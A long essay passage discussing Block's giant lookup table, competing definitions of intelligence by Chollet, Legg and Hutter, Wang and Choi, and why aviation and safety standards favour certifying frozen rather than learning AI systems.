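The reply fails against someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. A fingerprint match is good evidence of who held a glass, even though it is logically possible for two people to have the same fingerprints. To weaken the evidence from conversation, Block would have to give a reason to expect unintelligent machines to pass actual tests, and a machine that nobody could ever build is not such a reason. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing needed only the weaker claim that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. Simpler programs such as ELIZA are a better reason for caution than the table,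 because they have fooled people in short conversations.

### What the table shows about machines in general

Aaronson also does not need the table to fit in the universe, but he uses it to defend machines against an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They hold that human mathematicians can see that their own rules of reasoning are consistent, and that no computer working by fixed formal rules can do the same, because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If their argument means that no program could match what people say and do, Aaronson's finite table of replies refutes it.

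Penrose responded that a computer might give the right answers by chance, without any understanding. Aaronson thinks this abandons the original claim, because Penrose had promised a task that people can perform and computers cannot, and now appeals to what goes on inside the computer.

One way for Penrose to keep the claim, according to Aaronson, is to argue that every program that passes the Turing test must be exponentially inefficient. Its running time, memory or length would have to grow exponentially with the length of the test, so no program could do much better than the giant table. If so, no computer in this universe could simulate a human brain. In 2011, Aaronson found no compelling evidence for such inefficiency and saw little hope of a proof, since theorists could not yet prove far simpler statements about how much computing a problem requires. Language models have since made that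 inefficiency much harder to believe in, because they hold long conversations using files that fit on ordinary disks.

The table replies well because it has an entry for everything, but a program that compact needs a different explanation. Aaronson reports that several writers think a compact program could reply as well only if it had representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, which one expects to find in a mind. He finds this view extremely interesting but won't commit to it, because it implies that of two machines with identical behaviour, the small one could be conscious and the huge one not. Others are less reluctant, and some would measure a system's intelligence by how much it can do for its size.

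### Turning a program into a table

McDermott thinks the huge machine might have a mind too. He argues from three ground rules, one of which is his ban on shortcuts. Another excludes any table that actors filled by playing out every possible conversation, because he thinks the judge would then be talking to the actors. The third is that nobody may rule out in advance a computer model of the human mind that accounts for everything except, perhaps, what experiences feel like. He would agree that a perpetual-motion machine would get "lousy gas mileage", and in the same way he agrees that a program that passed the test would be unintelligent if no such model is possible.

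These rules require a complete table whose contents no actor ever performed. McDermott proposes that a computer could make one from a program that models a person. It would use the kind of rewriting that compilers, which turn programmers' code into machine instructions, already use to make programs run faster.

A tiny program shows how this works. It keeps a running total, which starts at 0. At each turn it reads a 0 or a 1, adds it to the total, and prints "odd" or "even" accordingly. Suppose it runs for two turns. Only two inputs are possible at the first turn, so an optimiser can write a separate branch for each. In the branch for 1, the total has to be 1, so the optimiser does the addition straight away and leaves only an instruction to print "odd". It then treats the second turn in the same way inside each branch, which produces six rows:

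| Inputs so far | Total in the original program | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | odd |
| 0, 0 | 0 | even |
| 0, 1 | 1 | odd |
| 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| 1, 1 | 2 | even |

The finished table has only the first and last columns. It doesn't need the total, because the optimiser has already used it to work out every response. For 60 turns the table would need about 2.3 × 10^18 rows, while the program would be no longer than before.

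McDermott's Aunt Bertha program also runs in a loop. It reads the judge's remark, replies using a store of beliefs, and updates the store. Because the test lasts only an hour, the optimiser can unfold the loop turn by turn, with a branch for each of the 10^367 possible remarks, until the hour is up on every branch. Where the program would have made a random choice, the optimiser makes it in advance. McDermott proves that the result is equivalent to Block's table. It no longer contains the store of beliefs. The belief that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb remains only as the word "Herb" in an immense number of replies.

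Each step of the rewriting preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would lose its intelligence. He argues that if the model of Aunt Bertha had mental states at the start, the table has them too, though they last only an hour.

People who find this absurd often picture someone looking up answers. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, for instance, compare the table to a person who can find square roots only in a printed list. McDermott calls this "misplaced anthropomorphism" because it compares a whole person with the component that does the searching. In his view, the table can remember that the judge set three sums but can't remember looking anything up, just as people don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains.

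He adds that you can't tell from a tree of possible conversations what sort of machine produces them. Any computer that runs for a fixed time has finitely many possible states, and a complex program rarely returns to one, so its possible histories branch just as Block's tree does. Less than 8 kilobytes of memory is enough to record a position in a tree with 10^18,350 nodes. That memory could contain either a meaningless row number or statements about Herb and the weather.

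This last point is sound, but the argument from small steps is weaker. A man who loses one hair at a time still ends up bald, even though no single hair makes the difference. The rewriting also removes the dependence of later states on earlier ones, which Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson found missing in Blockhead. In the running-total program, the first input changes the total and the second response depends on the new total, whereas the table's entry for "1, 1" was in place before anyone typed anything. McDermott replies that this is a difference of detail, not of kind.

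McDermott's own ban on actors causes him more trouble. To fill in a branch, the optimiser needs the model's reply, and in general it can get that only by carrying out the model's computation for that conversation. By the time it finishes, it has run the model of Aunt Bertha through every conversation she could have. If running the model amounts to thinking, then the thinking happened during the optimisation and the table is a recording of it, which is why McDermott disqualified the actors' table. He points out that the rewriting rules have no mental states, but something without mental states can still record people who have them, as a film camera does.

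So McDermott has not shown that the table would be intelligent. He concludes only that nobody can dismiss the possibility "out of hand", and he does give a reason to accept that. Block treats the simplicity of the search as decisive, but McDermott shows that a table's contents can come from an arbitrarily rich process.

### Who did the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, had raised the question of the table's origin five years before McDermott. His *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) is about consciousness rather than intelligence in Block's sense. A GLUT is a giant lookup table, and GAZP is a principle directed against philosophers' "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If a philosopher supposes that a zombie's skull contains a table of everything a human brain would do, Yudkowsky replies that this is very improbable and asks, "Where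 did the GLUT come from?"

The same essay uses a small example to show how large the improbability is. Yudkowsky describes a programmer who stores the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 in a table of 10,000 entries, so that the program doesn't have to multiply each time. If the programmer filled the table with random numbers between 1 and 10,000, the chance that every entry would be right is 1 in 10^40,000, so if every entry is right, someone or something has done the multiplication.

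Block would probably agree, since he credits his machine's cleverness to its programmers. He would still deny that the table's history settles whether the machine has a mind, because he thinks a table produced by a cosmic accident would be unintelligent too. This is a fair answer about the machine's mind, but the accident remains unlikely, so anyone who meets a table that keeps giving right answers should conclude that something worked them out.

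McDermott observes that if philosophers may assume lucky accidents, they may equally assume a table that settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to people. Such a table would be useless in practice. Almost all accidental tables print gibberish, and people could not check more than a tiny fraction of one before the universe ended. They could trust an unchecked entry only if they knew something about how it got there.

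Engineers who write tables for real machines are in the same position. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, remark that a program that is just a huge lookup table feels like cheating, because it has packed all the computation into its code. Somebody has already worked out what the machine should do in each case, so it has little left to work out when it runs. If they misjudged a case, the machine will retrieve the wrong response every time that case comes up. If they generated the table from a program, the table will contain the program's mistakes. If the running-total program had started from 1 instead of 0, all six of its responses would be wrong, and nothing in the table would show why.

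Retrieval is fast, but someone has to get each entry right, and a method can save much of that work. Šekrst and Skansi describe how a child multiplies 771 by 81. The child multiplies 771 by 8 to get 6,168, using single-digit products learned by heart, then adds a zero to make 61,680, and finally adds 771 to reach 62,451. Someone would have to calculate 81,000 entries to build a table of every three-digit number times every two-digit number. The child needs about a hundred memorised products and a short procedure, which also works for four-digit numbers that the larger table leaves out.

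## The view that intelligence is handling what was not specified

A child who knows a hundred products by heart and a short procedure can multiply numbers that no table lists. Some AI researchers think intelligence is likewise the ability to handle cases that nobody wrote down. They can accept that Block's table would reply as well as he says and still deny that doing a specified task well amounts to intelligence, so they don't have to show that the table couldn't exist or that it would have a mind.

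The idea goes back to the first years of AI. In 1958 Friedberg wrote that there were two ways to get a machine to translate languages or direct an organisation. People could reduce the work to a science so exact that they could tell the machine precisely how to do it, or they could develop a machine that didn't need precise instructions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes Friedberg and builds a definition of intelligence around the second option.

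### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program can be skilled without learning anything, because its programmers did the learning. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers found that the program and what they had learned by building it carried over only to similar board games.

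AI researchers have long complained that whenever a computer masters a task, critics say the task never required thinking. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses a process with its product. He argues that the intelligence was in the engineers' work, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He says the same of a chatbot whose engineer has specified an answer to every possible query.

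Block also credited his machine's cleverness to its programmers, but he called the machine unintelligent because of how it processes information. Chollet is more concerned with how a system acquired its skill and what else it could learn to do.

### Two ways to buy skill

A developer can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, with built-in knowledge. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. He could see what kind of puzzle the tests contained, so he worked out the general solution himself and coded it.

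The other way is to use unlimited training data. Imagine a table that pairs situations in a video game with good moves. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. Developers can generate as many game situations as they like, so with enough entries the program can play as well as they want. But adding entries never improves how it judges similarity, so its power to generalise stays the same. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, remarks that a lookup table with enough examples can also predict accurately, since no case will be new to it. Bennett cares about how efficiently a system learns what caused the examples, since learning the cause lets it predict unfamiliar cases too.

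Chollet's best evidence that a system can be skilled without generalising well is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It played a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and after 45,000 years of simulated practice it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

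One program's losses don't prove that more data never improves generalisation. In 2019 Chollet believed that the neural networks of the time worked much like the similarity table, but he allowed that methods derived from them might later generalise better.

### What the developer knew

Whether a program generalises, in the sense of handling situations unlike those met before, depends on whose experience counts. Chollet calls generalisation system-centric if the situations are new to the system, and developer-aware if they are new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. If the rules also work on photographs the engineer never saw, the program generalises in the developer-aware sense, even though it has learned nothing.

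Chollet then distinguishes four grades:

| Grade | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only tasks that involve no uncertainty | Playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by checking every possibility; sorting lists with a method that someone has proved correct |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
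| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its creators could not have foreseen | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen; driving anywhere without human help |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Human beings |

In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad grade, a judgement that predates today's AI agents.

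The noughts-and-crosses program plays perfectly, but its method already covers every position that can arise. Block's table gets the same bottom grade because, if its programmers have done their job, it already covers every conversation.

To measure developer-aware generalisation, Chollet made a set of 1,000 puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that no developer could write a program for them in advance.

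His formal definition averages a score over many tasks. Leaving out the weights for how valuable each task is and how likely each course of training is, the score for one task is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution is still missing, given the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training cases. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, both with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The first system's score is its skill multiplied by 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second's is its skill multiplied by 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. A system that starts with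 the whole solution faces a difficulty of about zero, so its score is also about zero, however skilled it is.

Chollet gives an example of why the shortest program that fits the training data may not generalise. The data consist of two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program that answers "true" only for numbers above zero fits both points, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Storing examples can therefore help a system generalise, provided it also has a way to use them on new cases.

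### Performance across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also want to reward versatility, but they ignore where it came from. They summarise dozens of earlier definitions by saying that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

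- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, which they define by its policy.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

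The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. No computer can calculate K exactly, so researchers can only estimate an agent's score.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it is useless at everything except chess. They rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten, this learner takes the action that has brought the best reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it does better than chance in almost any environment with a simple pattern. Unlike Block's table, the learner's table starts empty and fills up during use.

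Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, Υ, depends only on an agent's policy, so a lookup table and a learner can have the same policy and therefore the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this, replying to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or a gigantic lookup table. Chollet would give a table credit only for what it could learn to do beyond what it already stores.

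### Adapting with too little knowledge

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, explains that Wang defines adaptation by effort rather than outcome, so an intelligent system makes the best use of what it has but may still fail. Chen also reports that Wang's definition was the most popular of nine in a survey of researchers and engineers published in 2018, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing.

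Wang's definition excludes Block's table, because Block supposes that the table has a good reply to everything and enough room to store the replies. Legg and Hutter think Wang's condition that resources be limited is either unnecessary or wrong. The definition needn't mention limited resources if every real system has them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because their resources were no longer limited.

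Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sides with Wang. Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which depends on the machine that runs the program. Bennett points out that any agent can be optimal on Legg and Hutter's measure if the machine is chosen to suit it. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, though they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent ones.

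### Intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures how much a system can do for its size. He defines a system's intelligence density as

density = log N ÷ C

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of its full description, including program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone give a shorter description of the other. This stops a system from raising its score by rephrasing one answer many times. With C in bits, the logarithm is to base 2.

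Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the 100 products of single digits, at about 7 bits each, takes about 700 bits, and a table of 10,000 products would take about 70,000. The school method needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, which makes about 800 bits in all. It can multiply any two n-digit numbers, and there are about 10^(2n) such pairs.

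| System | log₂ N | C in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 100 products | 6.6 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Table of 10,000 products | 13.3 | 70,000 | 0.0002 |
| School method, 2-digit numbers | 13.3 | 800 | 0.017 |
| School method, 100-digit numbers | 664 | 800 | 0.83 |
| School method, 1,000-digit numbers | 6,644 | 800 | 8.3 |

Choi prints 0.00005 for the larger table, but his formula gives 0.0002. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which depends on how density changes as the range of inputs grows. A table's density falls towards zero, so Choi says that the table memorises. The method's description stays the same length, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says that the method knows multiplication.

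He applies the same formula to a version of Block's machine that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000^100 = 10^400 conversations, and each reply takes about 1,300 bits, so C is about 10^403 bits. Log₂ N is about 1,300, so the density is about 10^−400.

Choi says his criterion for knowing is generalisation, but he uses the word differently from Chollet. The school method is provably correct for all numbers, so on Chollet's scale it shows no generalisation, just like the sorting method, but Choi treats it as a model case. He sets aside whether a system got its rule from a programmer, training or evolution, and treats the ability to form new rules as a separate matter, which he calls understanding.

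Choi's measure detects compactness, which is different from the ability to handle unspecified cases. Nobody has listed the product of every pair of 1,000-digit numbers, but the instruction "multiply them" specifies each product. A system can therefore perform very well on unlisted cases even if every case it faces has been specified.

### A discovery or a choice of words

A critic may say that these researchers have only decided how to use the word "intelligence" and have discovered nothing about intelligence itself. Chollet largely agrees, since he says his definition is meant to be useful for research and isn't the "one true" definition. Choi answers that his formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a real kind of thing, and still measures a real physical quantity if it isn't.

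Chen takes a standard for such cases from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, they should ask whether the new concept is close enough to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. He saw no point in asking whether it is correct. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

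By this standard, Chen finds fault with both learning efficiency and adaptation as accounts of intelligence. Children learn more easily than adults, so if intelligence were learning efficiency, people would become less intelligent as they grew up. Tardigrades are tiny animals so well adapted that they survive freezing and great pressure, but hardly anyone would call them intelligent. Chollet can partly answer the first point. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which is used on new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skill, and Chollet aims to measure only the first. Adults could then have less fluid intelligence than children but more crystallised intelligence.

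The disagreement over Block's table seems to be about words. Chollet could agree with Legg and Hutter on every fact about the table and still differ on whether to call it intelligent. But whether skill at specified tasks predicts success at unspecified ones is an empirical question, and an engineer can use the defeats of OpenAI Five as evidence about it without deciding what intelligence is.

### Whether intelligence depends on the designer

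Developer-aware generalisation seems to make a machine's intelligence depend on its developer's knowledge. Suppose two engineers independently write the same program for telling cats from dogs, but only one of them has seen the test photographs. Chollet's informal definition implies that only the other engineer's program generalises to those photographs.

His formula avoids this result because it calculates difficulty from the system's own initial state. The designer's knowledge counts only if it is in the machine, so identical machines get identical scores. But the formula also gives both programs a score near zero, because each starts out able to do the task. A fixed program therefore gets no credit even when it handles cases its designer never imagined, although it generalises under the informal definition.

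Nobody can calculate the difficulty exactly, because it too relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Testers have to ask what the developers could have seen, which is why ARC has private puzzles. The designer's knowledge is then evidence about the machine. Similarly, a teacher who learns that a pupil saw the exam paper in advance will discount the mark, but won't think the leak changed the pupil's ability.

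### The adder that does not know addition

Choi's criterion leads to the odd conclusion that adders, the circuits that add numbers inside a computer, compute sums without knowing addition. An adder for n-bit numbers accepts N = 2^(2n) pairs, so log₂ N is 2n. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles log₂ N, but it also requires about twice as many parts, so the density, which is the ratio of the two, stays constant.

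This seems harsh. A 64-bit adder gives the right answer for about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of numbers, and a textbook design does it with about 320 simple components, which is far too few to store all those answers.

Choi agrees that adders are far more efficient than tables, but he defends the verdict with a distinction from the theory of computation. A uniform method is one program that works for inputs of every size, while a non-uniform method uses a different circuit for each size. The distinction matters because a designer who is allowed to build a new circuit for each size can wire in answers that no single program could compute. A 64-bit adder also fails on 65-bit numbers, whereas someone who knows how to add can add those too.

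A critic can object that every real computer runs out of memory, so no machine adds numbers of unlimited length. Choi answers that paper or extra memory is working space, separate from the system's own description. For example, a person who needs a pencil to multiply large numbers still knows how to multiply.

That answer helps the adder too. If a designer connects a one-bit adder to a memory and a small circuit that feeds it one pair of digits at a time, the result can add numbers of any length with a fixed description, so it knows addition by Choi's criterion. The 64-bit adder does the same operation with 64 copies of the one-bit adder instead of using one 64 times. So Choi's distinction is sound as a claim about which designs extend to larger inputs. But it is little help in judging how well a given circuit does its job, and someone who only adds 64-bit numbers loses nothing by using one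 that doesn't "know" addition.

### When skill is all anyone wants

Chollet similarly concedes that skill at any task is the right thing to measure when, and only when, the system's whole purpose is to handle that task "as initially specified". Someone who wants only a chess machine has no reason to care whether it could learn draughts. When people can list or describe every possible input, they can also judge a program by inspecting how it works, and can sometimes prove that it is optimal.

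The debate about certifying machines depends on this concession. A program proved correct for every input is in Chollet's lowest grade, yet it may be what a safety authority wants. A level-crossing controller, for example, does not need to be intelligent, and its predictability is a reason to trust it.

The concession holds only if the measure of performance captures everything people expect of the system. Chollet warns that once developers settle on an objective, they and their training methods will take any shortcut that satisfies it, often at the expense of whatever it leaves out. Performance on the specified task is also a poor guide if a system must handle situations its creator didn't plan for, or adjust without help when the task or its surroundings change. The crossing controller, for example, meets its specification even though it ignores a stalled lorry. Chollet thinks most real-world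 uses of robots are too unpredictable for anyone to define the whole objective beforehand, so developers have to aim directly at flexibility.

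## The case for certifying fixed, pre-specified behaviour

Safety engineers can build an argument from Chollet's concession about tasks specified in advance. If people can state the right response to every situation a machine will encounter, a fixed machine that gives those responses does everything they need. Letting it learn during use can't add any function they asked for and risks introducing behaviour that nobody has examined.

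Suppose 1,000 aircraft carry the same landing software and each copy learns from its own flights. A month later, they could be running 1,000 different programs, none of them the one the engineers tested. Most may have improved, but the engineers can't tell from the old test results which ones have got worse.

Fixed behaviour also makes it easier to say who is responsible. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for their designs. It is fairer to expect this of a designer who specified the behaviour beforehand than of one whose machine learned it later.

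The argument applies only to tasks that people can specify. The rules for aircraft software show how much work that takes.

### How developers get aircraft software approved

Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines that the standards body RTCA published in 2011. The rigour depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
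|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in every decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing |

At the stricter levels, developers write requirements in two layers. High-level requirements state what the software has to do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

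The developers then record links between requirements, code and tests. Reviewers can use these links to check whether each requirement has been implemented and tested, and whether a requirement calls for each piece of code. Testers write tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would repeat any misreading by the programmer.

Aviation rules don't cover level crossings, but the crossing controller makes a handy example. Its requirement could be "Warn if a train is on the crossing, or if a train is on an approach and is not leaving." A programmer can write this as one decision with three conditions. Two tests, one that ends in a warning and one that ends in silence, might run every statement. But neither test need involve a departing train, so they could miss the mistake of a programmer who forgot about departures. Level A requires tests in which each condition changes the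 outcome by itself, and four of the eight combinations are enough:

| Test | Train on the crossing | Train on an approach | Train is leaving | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Stay silent |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Warn |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Warn |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay silent |

In each of three pairs of tests, only one condition differs, and the response changes. Tests 1 and 2 differ in whether a train is on the crossing, tests 1 and 3 in whether one is approaching, and tests 3 and 4 in whether one is leaving.

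Structural coverage, a measure of which code the tests exercise, also helps find unintended functions. Suppose a programmer left in a line that silences the signal when a maintenance switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage results show that the line never ran. The developers then have to find out why, and either add and test the requirement they forgot or remove the line if it has no purpose.

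### Why learning undoes the approval

All these steps depend on the software staying the same. A trace link points to specific code, and a test result shows what one version did. Developers can change approved software, but they must work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant checks and get the new version accepted before it flies. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that current standards assume people have completely specified and verified the correct behaviour before operation. They find it unclear whether such standards can apply to systems that keep adapting in the field.

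A defender of learning systems could answer that a learner is a fixed program too. Its responses depend only on its starting point and its history, so engineers could in principle certify the whole program in advance, including how it learns.

Adaptive behaviour is hard to certify because there are so many cases to check. A crossing controller with one stick relay has eight possible readings and two relay positions, so 16 cases cover everything it can do. If an engineer replaces the relay with a learner that adjusts 100 32-bit numbers, the learner has 2^3,200 possible settings, or about 10^963. The engineer would have to show that it responds properly in every setting it could reach. If the engineer freezes the numbers, there is only one setting to check.

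### What IEC 61508 discourages

Outside aviation, many industries base their safety rules on IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people from hazards. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding. In the 2010 edition, a table of software design techniques lists both "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended for levels 2 to 4. In dynamic reconfiguration, a system rearranges itself while running, for example by moving its work to other hardware after a fault.

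The same table recommends "graceful degradation", in which a failing system drops its less important functions and keeps the vital ones. Designers can decide in advance which functions to drop first. So the standard allows a system to change what it does after a fault, but advises caution when the system has to work out the change itself.

This table lists AI for fault correction as not recommended, but a developer may still use it after justifying the choice and getting the safety assessor's agreement. The table has no entry for a trained network that, say, recognises people standing near a robot. It is therefore not a general ban on AI, though people sometimes cite it as one.

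### Systems that have learned and systems still learning

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stops learning before it goes into use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. A designer can use data collected in service to train a better version of a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. With learning AI, nobody can approve each version, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA warns that such a system may learn something false and get worse. It treats the assurance of learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

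The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require only that a system does its intended job and that its failures pose an acceptable risk. But the detailed methods for software don't suit neural networks well. A designer can explain why a line of ordinary code is there, but not why one of a network's thousands of weights has its value, so the weights can't be traced to requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, known as structural coverage, is also of little use. A typical network puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can exercise all the code.

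Only part of the DO-178C method therefore works for a frozen model. Test results remain valid because the model doesn't change, but reviewers can't check its responses by reading it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to address this with "learning assurance", which would require developers to show that their data are correct and representative, that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions.

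EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them. Even with frozen models, EASA would at first keep machine learning out of aircraft components at levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on data without labelled answers, it would accept only level D.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has set similar limits. According to slides on the draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that train on labelled examples and do not adapt in use, up to level C. The committee presents excluding online learning as a way to limit risk.

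These limits were still provisional in late 2026. EUROCAE (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind, but it is still a draft. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target date of 31 December 2026 for the standard, and mid-2027 for a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

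EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. By September 2026 the comment period had closed but EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation.

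EASA (2026) has also released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Neither addition requires a system to learn in service, since a developer can train it in a simulator and then freeze it. The FAA's roadmap dates from 2024 and still appears to be in its first version. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that aviation currently has no certification process for AI-based systems.

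### How an operating domain shrinks the task

Nobody can say what a landing system should do in every situation, but people can limit the conditions in which it may operate. These conditions, such as the weather, the location and the state of the equipment, make up its operating domain. EASA asks for one domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the part that contains the trained model. Developers use the detailed one to choose their training data and later to check that the data received in service are of the expected kind.

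Limiting a domain leaves fewer cases to cover. In a method that Rueß and Burton describe, engineers pick n yes-or-no features of the surroundings, which divide the domain into 2^n cells, and take examples from each cell. Suppose a camera that finds runways has 30 relevant features, such as whether it is dark, whether the runway is wet and whether there is snow. That makes more than a billion cells. Fixing the value of one feature halves the number, so a domain limited to daylight, dry runways and no snow has an eighth as many cells, and fixing 20 features leaves 1,024.

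An engineer can state a requirement for each of the domain's 1,024 cells, so the specification is finite in that sense. But each cell still contains unlimited situations, because no two wet runways look quite alike. The engineer has to assume that a model will handle the whole cell if it handles the examples from it, and that the list of features leaves out nothing important.

For a trained model, the domain also partly replaces the tracing used for ordinary code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post about EASA's draft guidance, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. The post explains this as showing that an output arose within the declared limits, instead of showing which rule produced it. This assurance is much weaker than a trace link to the reason for a response, because it shows only that the developers had claimed the system could cope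 with those conditions.

The limits also have to hold in practice. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants where the domain ends and what people should not use the system for. If a pilot switches on the daylight system at dusk, the evidence for its safety no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

### A short list of acne treatments

Designers can limit a system's outputs as well as its surroundings. Suppose a health authority lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

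The list rules out the worst mistakes whatever the AI gets wrong. For example, the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. An inspector can confirm this by reading the list, without knowing how the AI works.

The list therefore pre-specifies the possible outputs but not the judgement about which treatment each patient should get, like a lookup table with its input column missing. If the list had five treatments, there would be 5^20, or about 95 trillion, ways to give one each to 20 patients, all of which would comply with the list. Most would be bad medicine, because a cream from the list can be wrong for a patient who is pregnant or whose rash isn't acne.

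The physicians' reviews have to supply the evidence about the judgement. If they found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physicians catch every serious error, that later patients resemble earlier ones, and that the AI stays the same. If the developer replaced the model after the 100th patient, those 100 approvals would be evidence about a system no longer in use. Loosening the reviews in stages makes sense only if the behaviour stays fixed or the count starts again after each change.

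### What narrow systems are good for

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that AI research should move beyond narrow systems, but gives a careful account of their strengths. Kriuk calls a system narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever new circumstances require different behaviour. This dependence is useful for certification because a person's changes can be approved before they are made.

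Because a narrow system's behaviour stays fixed, engineers can measure its error rate on a defined range of inputs and expect the same rate in use, as long as the inputs resemble those tested. Kriuk notes that regulators in medicine, finance and transport depend on such limits. But the error rate is an average, so engineers cannot use a rate of 1 in 10,000 to predict which case will go wrong or how the system will perform on new kinds of input.

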